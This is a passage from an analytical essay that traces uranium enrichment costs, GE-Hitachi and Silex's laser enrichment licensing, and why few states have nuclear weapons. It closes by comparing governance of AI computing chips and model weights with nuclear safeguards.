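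The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant on September 25, 2012, before it had answered the society's petition. A month later its staff advised the commissioners to deny the petition, and they did so in May 2013. In a blog post that Kearney (2013) reproduced in *NRC Blog Update 5/31 Assessing NRC's Nonproliferation Efforts*, the agency gave two main reasons: that nonproliferation was already an important part of its work, and that the federal government had diplomatic and intelligence resources for dealing with the question.

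The second reason is somewhat persuasive. A company that wants to build a plant in North Carolina knows little about the secret plans of foreign governments, and has a strong incentive to find that its plant poses no danger. However, the NRC did not arrange for anyone else to make a public assessment instead. *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013) records that the commissioners also told their staff to review the rules periodically for technologies that the agency had not licensed before, so they seem to have accepted that new methods might create new problems. Slakey called the refusal "unfortunate". Nearly 2,400 people had written to the NRC in support of the petition (APS, 2013).

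GLE never built the Wilmington plant, which CSIS attributes to low uranium prices. In this case the fuel market did more to stop laser enrichment than the campaign against it. General Electric and Hitachi's venture eventually sold its stake, leaving Silex Systems with 51% of GLE and the Canadian uranium company Cameco with 49%. GLE gave up the licence in January 2021 as part of the transfer, according to NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*.

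### Whether a laser plant would be easier to hide

Critics have always worried most that another country would copy the process and build a secret plant. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* (2026), by NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, cites a 2016 study which estimated that a laser plant smaller than a basketball court could make about 30 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one weapon. NTI contrasts this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres and which analysts can find on satellite images.

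The comparison exaggerates the advantage of lasers, because the two plants would do very different amounts of work. Making 30 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,800 SWU if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, and large commercial plants do millions of SWU a year. Kemp estimates that a centrifuge plant built to enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year would also be small.

| | Laser plant for about one weapon a year | Centrifuge plant for about one weapon a year |
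|---|---|---|
| Size | smaller than a basketball court (the 2016 study) | about a school cafeteria (Kemp) |
| Electricity | probably less than centrifuges | one diesel generator (Kemp) |
| Main equipment | powerful lasers and precision optics | rotors of special steel or carbon fibre |
| Other uses of that equipment | research, manufacturing and medicine | fewer |
| Record | laboratory experiments only, as far as anyone knows | several countries have built plants |

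A government that can hide a laser plant can probably hide a small centrifuge plant too. Lasers would also reduce warning time less than critics sometimes suggest. NTI notes that a plant with fewer stages might reach weapons grade sooner, but according to Wood and colleagues, the operators of a centrifuge plant could already begin switching to weapons-grade production within days.

Critics have a stronger argument about equipment. Governments tightly control the special steel and carbon fibre used in centrifuge rotors, and customs officers know to look out for them, but an order for lasers or optics could come from a hospital or a car factory. CSIS warns that a determined country might buy important components through front companies, as Pakistan did for its centrifuges. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already lists equipment specially designed for laser enrichment, along with some kinds of laser,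 but it cannot control every useful laser, just as governments could not control every steel tube that Pakistan wanted. Inspectors would also be less sure what to look for, because they have spent decades learning to recognise centrifuges.

GLE and its supporters, however, can point to how difficult the process has been to develop. NTI, which is worried about the technology, concedes that a secret programme would need highly specialised skills and that many states would find it hard to obtain powerful enough lasers. CSIS thinks the process is far beyond terrorist groups and worries instead about technically capable states such as Iran. The general physics is public, but Silex Systems and the American government keep the engineering details secret. The United States and Australia have had a treaty on the transfer of the technology since 1999.

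The centrifuge's history gives reason to doubt that the secrecy will last. Urenco's designs became harder to protect once it began building commercial plants, and GLE will face the same problem if it moves from a test site to a factory. A profitable plant would also show other governments that laser enrichment was worth pursuing, after 50 years of failures suggested otherwise. But a country that wants a bomb already has an easier option in the centrifuge, so laser enrichment probably adds less danger today than it would have if it had worked in the 1970s.

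### The second application

GLE chose a different site for its second attempt, beside the old diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which closed in 2013. The Department of Energy stores depleted uranium there and agreed in 2016 to let GLE use it. GLE has access to about 200,000 tonnes, according to Mercer (2026) in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*. Silex Systems calls the stock the largest above-ground uranium mine in the United States.

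The depleted uranium contains about 0.25% uranium-235, and GLE plans to enrich it to the natural level and sell it as a substitute for mined uranium. CSIS says this would be uneconomical with centrifuges. If the new waste contains 0.15% uranium-235, making a kilogram of natural-grade uranium takes about 1.3 SWU. At average 2025 prices, the enrichment would cost about $143 and the uranium would be worth about $152, or somewhat more because it is already in the form of a gas. At the spot price of $200 per SWU, the enrichment would cost more than $260. The plan makes sense mainly if lasers can enrich uranium for much less than the market price, and GLE has yet to prove at full scale that they can.

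The plant would also enrich uranium for reactors. American reactors use about 13 million SWU a year, and the country imports more than 70% of its enriched uranium, according to NTI. Russia supplied about a quarter of what American utilities bought in 2025. Congress has banned Russian imports, and the waivers still allowing some of them end on January 1, 2028. Supporters therefore argue for the plant on national security grounds and hardly mention household bills. This is a better argument than the one Slakey and Cohen were answering, although new centrifuge plants could also give the United States a secure supply.

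GLE completed a large-scale demonstration of SILEX at Wilmington in 2025. An independent review rated the technology at level 6 on the nine-level scale that American agencies use to judge how close a technology is to practical use. Level 6 is well beyond a laboratory experiment, but in March 2026 the NRC still described the process as under development.

### How the NRC dealt with proliferation

The NRC accepted GLE's application for review on August 4, 2025. A month later it asked the public what its environmental study of the plant should cover, and received 11 written comments. Some raised nuclear proliferation. Herrick, who lives in Kentucky, wrote about it at greatest length, with the support of two local environmental groups. Herrick argued that laser plants were relatively small and easy to hide, recalled how Khan had stolen centrifuge technology, and warned that uranium enriched to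 8%, the highest level GLE wanted to produce, would be a convenient starting point for further enrichment.

Herrick also greatly underestimated the plant's output, putting it at about 45 tonnes of fuel a year, or twice what one reactor needs. The planned 6 million SWU a year would make about 870 tonnes of fuel enriched to 4.5%, enough for more than 40 large reactors. Because the mistake understated the plant's importance, it does not weaken his argument that the NRC should have considered the wider consequences.

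The NRC's draft *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026) excludes nonproliferation and IAEA safeguards from its scope, along with the question of whether laser enrichment is technically ready. The staff said they would not consider comments on these subjects any further. Because the NRC had rejected the physicists' petition in 2013, no rule specifically required GLE to submit its own proliferation assessment.

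The subject came up again, indirectly, in May 2026, when opponents asked for a formal hearing. The Kentucky Resources Council, one of the groups that had supported Herrick, attached his comments to its request, but its main objection was that the Department of Energy might lack the legal power to sell the depleted uranium. Michael McVicker, a local business owner, raised concerns about earthquakes, groundwater and emergency planning. None of the objections the NRC staff summarised in their reply was specifically about proliferation.

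In NRC (2026), the staff opposed both requests. They argued that the council had not shown that the plant would affect any of its members, since the one it named lived about 17 miles away. They also argued that the council could not just attach old comments and expect the judges to find the arguments in them. These rules suit disputes about pollution, where the people at risk live near the plant, but work poorly for disputes about proliferation, which could harm people anywhere.

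The NRC's licensing board ended the opponents' case on July 9, and the council appealed. The agency had also planned a separate public hearing, which it would have held even if nobody objected. On August 26 the commissioners cancelled that hearing and ruled that the opponents' case had met the legal requirement for a hearing, according to the NRC's *CLI-26-12 Order* (2026).

The NRC examined how GLE would guard the plant, account for its uranium and protect secret information, and parts of the application were classified. These checks address the kind of lax security that Khan exploited in the Netherlands, but the public cannot learn from them whether a successful American plant would lead other countries to develop laser enrichment. CSIS still wants a comprehensive public assessment of that risk, because much of the current debate relies on studies of older laser methods.

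### The licence of November 2026

On October 26, 2026, Silex Systems' chief executive still expected the licence in early 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory milestone for US laser enrichment plant* (2026). The NRC issued it on November 30, two months ahead of schedule. The review took 16 months, half the time the agency had historically taken to review commercial enrichment plants, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026). The licence allows GLE to produce up to 6 million SWU a year, nearly half of what American utilities bought in 2025, and up to 2,000 tonnes a year of natural-grade uranium from the depleted stock.

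The plant would cost an estimated $1.76 billion, according to both Mercer and an article opposing it, CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026). That is about $290 for each SWU of yearly capacity, half the figure for the centrifuge plant that Areva once planned in Idaho. The estimate is uncertain because GLE had not finished the detailed design when it applied and nobody has built a plant of this kind before. If it is right, the plant's revenue could exceed its construction cost within two years of full production, at the price of about $180 per SWU that Silex Systems gives its investors.

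GLE plans to start building the plant in 2027 and to begin operating it in 2030, two years after the last waivers for Russian uranium end. It does not expect to reach full capacity until 2036. Cameco has agreed to buy everything the plant makes. The Department of Energy has awarded GLE up to $28.5 million, but has given billions of dollars to three other companies with enrichment projects.

GLE has started preparing the site but has not yet made a final investment decision. Its chief executive, Stephen Long, said after GLE received the licence that the company was still scaling up the technology and working on the commercial steps it needed to complete first. GLE held its previous licence for more than eight years without building anything.

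## 1945 to 2026: which enrichment costs fell and what limited the spread

Whether GLE builds its laser plant will depend largely on the price of an SWU. That price has fallen a long way over forty years, although the spot price has risen almost sixfold since 2018.

### The price of an SWU

Until October 1985 the US Department of Energy, which still used gaseous diffusion, charged $153 per SWU on short-term contracts, or about $460 in 2025 dollars. According to EIA, American utilities paid an average of $106.57 in 2006 (about $170 in 2025 dollars) and $142.22 in 2013 (about $197). EIA's *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) gives $97.66 for 2024, the lowest yearly average since at least 2006 after adjusting for inflation. The average rose 11% in 2025 but was still less than a quarter of the 1985 price after inflation. A government's list price is not strictly comparable with an average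 over many contracts, but that difference cannot explain such a large fall.

Lower electricity use probably accounts for most of the roughly $350 fall in the price of an SWU. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, switching from diffusion to centrifuges saves about $245 per SWU. Centrifuges also improved. Urenco's early machines did 1 SWU a year or less, and by 2004 its best ones were approaching 100, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The price did not fall a hundredfold, presumably because better machines also cost more to make.

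Short-term price changes have had little to do with technology. When enrichers have spare capacity, the price drops towards the running cost of their existing plants, as Nuclear Engineering International explained when the spot price reached $52. Demand was weak after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, and enrichers had already built the plants. The price kept falling, to $34 in 2018, then rose to $200 after Russia invaded Ukraine and Congress banned Russian imports. Centrus (2025) described prices as near historic highs, but that is true only before adjusting for inflation, since even $200 is less than half the 1985 price in real terms.

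Utilities buy mostly on long contracts, so these price swings reached them late. The average price they paid peaked in 2013, although market prices had been falling since 2009.

### Entry cost and frontier cost

The table gives all three costs in approximate 2025 dollars.

| Period | Unit cost | Entry cost | Frontier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, no market price | $10 billion (K-25, the method that worked) | the same plant |
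| 1980s | $460 per SWU in 1985 | under $3 billion (South Africa's whole bomb programme) | no comparable figure |
| 2006–2014 | 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU with centrifuges, average price $170 to $200 | $27 million (Kemp's estimate) | $3 billion (Areva's Idaho plant), $5 billion (American Centrifuge) |
| 2018–2026 | average price $109 in 2025, spot price from $43 to $200 | probably similar | $1.8 billion (GLE's laser plant, not yet built) |

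The entry costs cover different things. K-25's figure includes the added cost of building in a hurry during wartime. South Africa's covers six simple bombs as well as the uranium for them, and the programme employed no more than 400 people. Kemp's figure of $20 million, or $27 million in 2025 dollars, is for a small centrifuge plant and leaves out the cost of anything going wrong. Libya spent at least $100 million without enriching any uranium.

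A real programme might therefore cost many times Kemp's estimate. But even fifty times that estimate would be about $1.4 billion, while a single large power reactor can cost $10 billion. Any government that can seriously consider nuclear power can afford to try to build a bomb. The difference between Kemp's minimum and South Africa's actual spending would still matter for very poor countries.

Frontier cost has fallen much less. A competitive plant still costs billions of dollars, although it does far more work than K-25 did.

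Even wealthy countries with long experience of enrichment do not always develop their own commercial centrifuges. France had enriched uranium by diffusion since the 1960s, but when Areva replaced its diffusion plant, it used the same centrifuges as Urenco. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Areva also planned to use them in Idaho, in a near copy of the new French plant. According to EIA, American utilities bought their enrichment from only four sellers in 2025.

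Both construction costs and swings in the price of enrichment keep competitors out. Areva's plant, with a capacity of 3.3 million SWU a year, would have earned about $470 million a year at the average price of 2013 and about $110 million at the spot price of August 2018. Established enrichers have already paid for most of their capacity and can add to it in small steps. Kemp suspects that Russia, whose centrifuges are very cheap to build, has kept adding capacity it cannot use to drive its competitors out.

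The American Centrifuge project is an example of a commercial programme that went badly. USEC (now Centrus) wanted to build a centrifuge plant in Ohio to replace its loss-making diffusion plant, using a machine far larger than Urenco's. After 2009, falling prices made the project hard to finance. Power Magazine quoted the Stanford economist Geoffrey Rothwell, who thought USEC was unlikely to survive without continuous federal money until the plant was finished. USEC filed for bankruptcy in 2014.

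Centrus is expanding the Ohio plant with help from its customers. In August 2026 X-energy, a developer of small reactors, agreed to prepay for some of its enrichment, according to Nuclear News' *Centrus, X-energy sign enrichment contract as TRISO-X expands TX-1 campus* (2026). The project has a better chance than it did in 2009 because prices are higher and the law keeps out most Russian competition.

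Iran and North Korea, which had much weaker industries but did not have to make a profit, started up enrichment plants while USEC was failing.

### Kemp's argument

Kemp's 2014 article begins with K-25, which shaped how people pictured enrichment and in 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to the passage that Milan quotes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to make enough material for one bomb a year. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in autumn 2025, Kemp compared K-25, which could supply about 20 bombs a year, with a centrifuge plant of equal output. The centrifuge plant would take up 25,000 square feet, about a seventy-fifth of K-25's floor area, and use about as much electricity as an office building of that size.

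On this argument, the basic centrifuge has stayed the same since the 1960s, while most countries' industries have improved. Ordinary workshops can now build a machine that once required the best in the world. The machine also needs no materials that export controls could block, according to the abstract of Kemp's article.

Kemp tested this against history. He told MIT News that he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies.

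Summaries of the article give different totals. The abstract refers to 20 countries, one fewer than the number of programmes, perhaps because one country had two. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of the 20 states built their plants without outside help and that several others could have done so. Nextgov counts 14 countries that obtained centrifuges with minimal resources. The two totals may measure different things, since a country could use few people and still have foreign help. On either count, most of the countries Kemp studied support his argument.

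In the lecture he added that countries had needed about 24 months on average to develop a centrifuge good enough for a weapons plant. Australia's project, which began in the 1960s, was the slowest, taking about six years. It never employed more than six people, none of whom had worked on enrichment or similar machinery.

Those times cover only research and development. A country must then build a plant and run it long enough to accumulate material, which took Pakistan about seven years after it first enriched uranium. An average of development times also necessarily leaves out programmes that never produced a suitable machine, such as Libya's. Kemp's 24 months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a competent team would need for research and development, but not of how long a typical government would need to get a bomb.

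Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, but he does not want to abolish export controls. He accepts that they force a country to develop its own machines and spend time correcting its mistakes, make advanced centrifuges harder to obtain, and help against other routes to a bomb, such as plutonium. Controls might also cause a badly organised state to fail by adding to the problems it already has.

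### The case against Kemp

An obvious objection is that the countries that caused the most alarm did not follow the path Kemp describes. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* (2003), from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, countries such as Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Iraq fits the same pattern. Its centrifuge programme began in 1987 and made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped it build and test a version of an old Urenco design (Wood and colleagues, *Physics Today*, 2008).

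Albright's evidence about what these countries bought is strong, and far more detailed than anything on the other side. It is weaker evidence of what they could have done, because a government in a hurry will buy a part it could eventually have made. Iran and North Korea later made their own centrifuges, which suggests that by then they had the necessary industry, but they had also spent years learning from the machines they bought.

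Alexander Montgomery, the political scientist who attributed Libya's failure largely to missing tacit knowledge, now goes further. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he argues that Khan's help slowed his customers down. He thinks most of the difficulty comes after a country acquires a technology, when it must make the technology work with its own people and suppliers and fit it into the rest of its programme, while other governments try to stop it.

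Montgomery's main example is Pakistan, which dropped a planned simple centrifuge for Khan's more complicated design, even though it lacked the industry to make it. Khan's plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its eventual design, against an average of two for simpler machines that countries developed themselves. Pakistan's purchases also exposed its program, because American and British intelligence could track the parts. Iran and Libya later had the same problems with the design and with detection.

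The comparison of six years with two is less decisive because, as Montgomery points out, the countries that seek foreign help are often those least able to use it. Many of the countries that developed simple centrifuges alone had better engineers and industry than Pakistan, and would probably have been quicker with any design. Pakistan and North Korea have the bomb, and Iran had enough 60% enriched uranium for about ten bombs, so it is hard to accept Montgomery's view that the overall effect of Khan's network was a success for nonproliferation.

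Neither Kemp nor Montgomery believes that stolen blueprints are the main thing a country needs, but they disagree about how many countries have the organisation to do without them. Kemp thinks poor management is an obstacle for a small group of states, while Montgomery thinks it is one of several obstacles that most would face. Australia's six beginners support Kemp's view. The experience of Libya supports Montgomery's, and so to some extent does that of Japan, where most of the centrifuges in a large plant eventually broke down. Brazil has had similar trouble, and according to Kemp, neither country has learned how to make the machines last. A commercial plant needs that skill, but a weapons programme could tolerate many more breakdowns.

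### Which states enrich uranium

Fourteen states had enrichment plants, not counting any secret plants, before the bombing of Iran in 2025. Kemp divides enrichers into those with large plants, which sell fuel commercially, and those with small plants, which could enrich enough uranium for a few bombs a year but not for many reactors.

| States | Scale | Main origin of the technology | Nuclear weapons |
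|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Britain, France, China | commercial | own programmes, later also partnership or legal purchase | yes |
| Germany, Netherlands | commercial | own programmes, then Urenco | no |
| India | small | mainly own programme | yes |
| Argentina, Brazil, Japan | small | mainly own programmes | no |
| Pakistan | small | designs from Urenco, parts bought abroad | yes |
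| North Korea | small, growing | Khan's network, then own manufacture | yes |
| Iran | unknown since the bombing | Khan's network, then own designs | no |

The danger of an enrichment plant does not depend on capacity alone. Kemp estimates that a typical Dutch plant, which supplies about 40 reactors, could instead make material for 800 bombs a year. He estimates that Japan could make enough material for 15 a year, though he had not updated that figure recently, and observes that Americans worry about Iran's smaller capacity but not Japan's because Japan is a friend.

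The number of states that could enrich uranium is larger and much less certain. Australia, Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and stopped, and South Africa enriched uranium for bombs it later gave up. All four could presumably start again, and they bring the number of states with enrichment experience to at least 18. Kemp's estimate of nearly every state is the upper limit. Many other industrial countries, such as South Korea, plainly have the engineers, but nobody can say exactly how many countries could enrich uranium, because most governments have never tried.

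### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could make them. The restraint of governments that never wanted a bomb is almost no evidence about cost, because they would not have built one at any price. Kemp's history could understate the difficulty of enrichment, because it covers countries that decided to develop a centrifuge, and some others may have stayed out because they expected to fail.

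The most informative countries are those that wanted a bomb, or at least the ability to make one, and did not end up with it. In the 2025 lecture, Kemp counted about 25 countries that had wanted one or the other at some time. Excluding the nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa leaves about 15. If cost were the main barrier, many of these would have given up because they ran out of money.

Few seem to have done so. Montgomery thinks that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany only explored the idea, and that Brazil and Argentina went only a little further, because none of them had a clear reason to continue. All seven countries had the money. Libya had oil wealth but lacked a working state. Iraq lost its programme through a war and the inspections that followed.

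Cost does matter if it includes the penalties other countries impose in response. Kemp roughly estimates that sanctions have cost Iran $360 billion since 1995, mostly in lost exports and investment. That is thousands of times the price of a minimal centrifuge plant. A country that depends on foreign trade might give up on a bomb to avoid such losses, however cheap the technology became. But a government may knowingly accept them, as North Korea has.

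#### Skill and export controls

Lack of skill explains some failures, especially Libya's, but it cannot explain why Sweden or Japan has no bomb. If skill were the main limit, the number of nuclear-armed states should have risen as education and industry spread. Instead, new weapons programmes became less frequent. Kemp counts about one every three years since 1940, but only one every six years since 1990.

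Controls have caused real delays, though nobody has been able to measure them well. In 1964, Union Carbide's analysts thought that withholding American knowledge would delay most countries by two or three years. A delay of that length will not stop a determined government, but a less determined one may give up before it succeeds. The embargo of the 1990s delayed Libya, which gave up its programme before its largest order was complete.

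Montgomery also values controls as a source of information, because a country that has to buy a restricted material abroad may reveal what it is doing. This works only if the country needs such material, and Kemp argues that a sufficiently simple centrifuge does not require any.

#### The chance of being caught

Safeguards deter a government only if it expects inspectors or spies to find its plant. According to Physics Today, a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a restaurant or canteen, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000. A centrifuge plant does not stand out in satellite heat images, and it leaks too little gas for sensors more than a few kilometres away to detect.

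Kemp says foreign intelligence took about six years to find Iran's programme, 16 to find Libya's and 21 to find China's. The United States watched no country more closely than the Soviet Union, but did not officially conclude that it had centrifuges until 34 years after the first Soviet plant. Some analysts had suspected it earlier, but the intelligence community as a whole assumed the Soviets still used diffusion, as the Americans did.

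These figures may make hiding a programme look easier than it is. Libya's programme was barely active for much of the 16 years, so there was little to find. Agencies discovered the Iranian programme while watching people who also worked with Pakistan, so a country that buys abroad is more likely to be discovered than one that works alone. Kemp himself says most intelligence officials are confident that no country has a secret nuclear arsenal, because somebody eventually talks or is overheard on the telephone. Governments may therefore fear exposure even if plants are hard to detect by technical means.

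#### Alliances, norms and the lack of demand

Alliances explain more about which countries built bombs. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built their first bombs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and none of them could rely on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan could rely on it, but both began to pursue a bomb anyway and stopped under American pressure. Protection reduced their need for a weapon, and dependence on the United States made it dangerous for them to continue. There are too few cases to separate the two effects. Alliance also did not stop Britain and France, which were close American allies when they built their first bombs.

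Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and Jenkins regards it as a great success. He wrote in 2014 that only nine members were known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining, and that all but Iraq and Syria had given it up, or been persuaded to, well short of a bomb. His account does not fit North Korea, which joined the treaty, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006, but the record is otherwise impressive. Jenkins thinks members stay because they do not want an arms race with their neighbours, and perhaps also because they fear being attacked before they finish a weapon. Attacks by Israel and the United States have since given them more reason for that fear.

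It is harder to tell whether governments also refrain because they think nuclear weapons are wrong. Kemp believes such norms matter and could become stronger, as they did for chemical weapons, where other countries shunned the few that used them. But a government that refrains for its own security has good reasons to say it is acting on principle. The treaty's members would also appear to be following a norm if they were simply satisfied with their allies and with their neighbours' restraint.

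Lack of demand fits the evidence best, though it is more a result of the other explanations than a separate one. Alliances, the treaty and the fear of sanctions all make a government want a bomb less. Kemp named three kinds of state that might still want one: those with few foreign ties, such as North Korea, those that believe they have made enemies of great powers, such as Iran, and those whose existence is in danger. These reasons are political, so they can change much faster than a country's industry can.

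### Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the next enrichers

The United States has tried to limit enrichment through the agreements it requires before American companies can export reactors. The United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or recover plutonium from used fuel in order to get reactors. Saudi Arabia has refused to do the same. In autumn 2025, Kemp said the Trump administration was negotiating an agreement with Saudi Arabia that, according to leaks, did not appear to restrict enrichment. If Saudi Arabia gets an agreement without that restriction, a clause in the Emirates' agreement will release the Emirates from their promise.

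To help secure South Korea's fuel supply, its state nuclear company, KHNP, and the trading company POSCO International agreed in 2025 to support Centrus's expansion in Ohio. In a joint statement that November, the United States also supported a process leading to enrichment in South Korea for peaceful purposes. An enrichment plant could supply fuel for the country's large nuclear industry, but it would also give South Korea, which has a nuclear-armed neighbour, the option of building a bomb.

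Neither country is waiting for enrichment to get cheaper. Both could buy fuel for less than it would cost to make their own, but as Physics Today pointed out, the fuel market has mainly been shown to work between friendly countries. A government that has paid for a reactor may not want a foreign supplier to be able to shut it down by withholding fuel. Kemp objects that an enrichment plant gives a country secure fuel only if the country can also make the finished fuel assemblies, and he suspects that many governments value nuclear power partly for the weapons option. He calls this an opinion, and it is difficult to test, because a government would ask for the same plant whether it wanted secure fuel or the weapons option.

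These two countries want American reactors, fuel or protection, so American officials have more influence over them than they had over Pakistan or North Korea. Allowing enrichment would be a political choice about which governments to trust, and it would make the next government harder to refuse. Kemp says an Iranian ambassador has told him several times that Iran only wants to be treated like Japan.

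### How much of the original claim survives

Enrichment costs stayed high only for commercial plants. A company that wants to compete with Urenco or Rosatom still needs billions of dollars and a good centrifuge. The price of enrichment fell by about three quarters between 1985 and 2025, and the minimum cost of a weapons plant fell much further. How much further depends on Kemp's estimate, but even South Africa's actual spending was well under half the cost of K-25.

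Enrichment spread mainly through states' own research, partnerships such as Urenco and legal trade, rather than through theft and smuggling. Of the 14 states with enrichment plants in early 2025, only Pakistan, Iran and North Korea owed their start mainly to illicit transfer, although the Soviet programme also used captured scientists. Illicit transfer played a much larger part among governments that sought a bomb against American wishes after 1975. Pakistan, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Iraq, which are the cases people remember, all depended on secret purchases.

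The evidence that high costs kept everyone else out is poor, though people who make the claim usually assume they did. Sweden, Japan and Australia could pay for a weapons programme and chose not to have one, and countries started new programmes less often as the technology became easier. Cost may well have discouraged some poor countries that never tried, but there is no record of how many of them wanted a bomb.

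## 2023 to 2026: computing power compared with uranium, and the objections

Researchers were comparing AI with nuclear technology by 2015, and the comparison became more common after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, proposed an international body similar to the IAEA. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, a 2023 paper, Mauricio Baker argued that verifying limits on AI would not have to be harder than verifying nuclear arms treaties had been, if governments prepared early and focused on chips.

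*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments could regulate AI through compute. An appendix contains the most detailed comparison of compute with uranium enrichment. The paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

### Whether a chip is like uranium or like a centrifuge

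In the appendix's diagram, miners and mills turn uranium ore into yellowcake, a concentrated powder, and enrichment turns the yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on the chips produces a model below or above some level of ability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and their products have both safe and harmful uses.

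According to a footnote, the comparison is inexact. Chips process the training data, so they are more like centrifuges than uranium.

| Enrichment | AI in the diagram | AI in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Material going in | chips | data |
| Centrifuge | no counterpart | chip |
| Enrichment plant | data centre | data centre |
| Product | trained model | trained model |

The difference matters to anyone who hopes to copy nuclear safeguards for AI. Inspectors can follow a quantity of uranium from one stage to the next and check that none is missing. A centrifuge can enrich one batch after another, so counting centrifuges shows their owner's capacity but not how it has been used. Counting chips has the same limit, because a chip can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

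If chips are like centrifuges, the relevant precedent is the controls on centrifuge equipment, which Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all evaded. But an advanced AI chip, unlike a basic centrifuge, cannot be made in an ordinary workshop.

### Few makers and millions of chips

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Large data centres are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can keep them from particular buyers. Officials can count them and measure their performance. Very few companies can make the chips.

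On the last point, the authors think compute may have an advantage over nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making chips depend on a single company. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need.

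The difference is, if anything, larger than the count of manufacturers suggests. Khan's network bought centrifuge parts from a Malaysian engineering firm with no nuclear experience, but a firm like that could not make an advanced processor from a set of drawings.

Counting chips has proved harder than the theory suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. It had identified the data centres that house 15% of the total. These figures come largely from public information, and inspectors with access to sales records would presumably do better. Still, before the bombing of June 2025, the IAEA could state Iran's stock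 of 60% enriched uranium to the nearest 100 grams.

Large data centres are fairly easy to detect for now, as enrichment plants once were. A diffusion plant needed its own power station, but a small centrifuge plant can run on one diesel generator. Koopmanschap and Barten expect AI to follow a similar course if dangerous models come to need less compute. They think that governments could still track new chips and monitor declared data centres, but that finding hidden ones would become impractical.

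### Border checks without radiation

Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder than uranium to detect at ports because they are not radioactive. Inspectors also use radiation to work out what nuclear material a plant holds, and they have nothing comparable for chips.

The first of these problems has a nuclear precedent, since centrifuge parts are not radioactive either. The authorities diverted the ship BBC China in 2003 because they had intelligence about the network that had sent the parts on board. Governments will have to catch smuggled chips in much the same way, unless the chips can report their own location. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require companies to verify where their chips are.

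The second, more serious problem is that knowing a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 proposed ways of monitoring or controlling chips. Governments can already use cloud companies' billing records, electricity readings and visits by inspectors. But the methods a treaty would need most, such as chips that securely record how much work they have done, are still being researched. Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering with these chips to leave evidence, even if it could not be prevented. The IAEA works to the same standard.

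### Weights and the missing nuclear parallel

The limit that most worries Sastry and colleagues is the release of a model's weights, for which they find no obvious parallel in nuclear history. People can copy a bomb design as easily as a model, but they still need highly enriched uranium to build the bomb. Somebody who downloads weights has the finished model, and running it takes much less compute than training it. A person with moderate machine learning skills can therefore skip training, the most expensive stage.

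Libya's experience supports this argument, since it had centrifuge drawings and manuals but lacked people who could use them to build a working plant. The developer's staff have already done the corresponding work for a released model. The closest nuclear equivalent to such a model would be highly enriched uranium that anyone could duplicate for almost nothing.

Sastry and colleagues cite Kemp's 2014 article as evidence that nuclear information is often not enough by itself. But Kemp's main conclusion is that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge unaided, which fits poorly with the claim in their appendix that controlling nuclear technology has helped keep the number of nuclear states low.

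Anyone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented as an open model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under most plausible rules, an offender who wanted AI systems to carry out forbidden research by themselves would need both capable weights and unmonitored chips.

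Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that running a downloaded model does not teach a country to train one. Buying reactor fuel likewise does not teach a country to enrich uranium. The difference between using a technology and knowing how to produce it matters to a government that wants independence, but hardly at all to a criminal who wants to use a model once.

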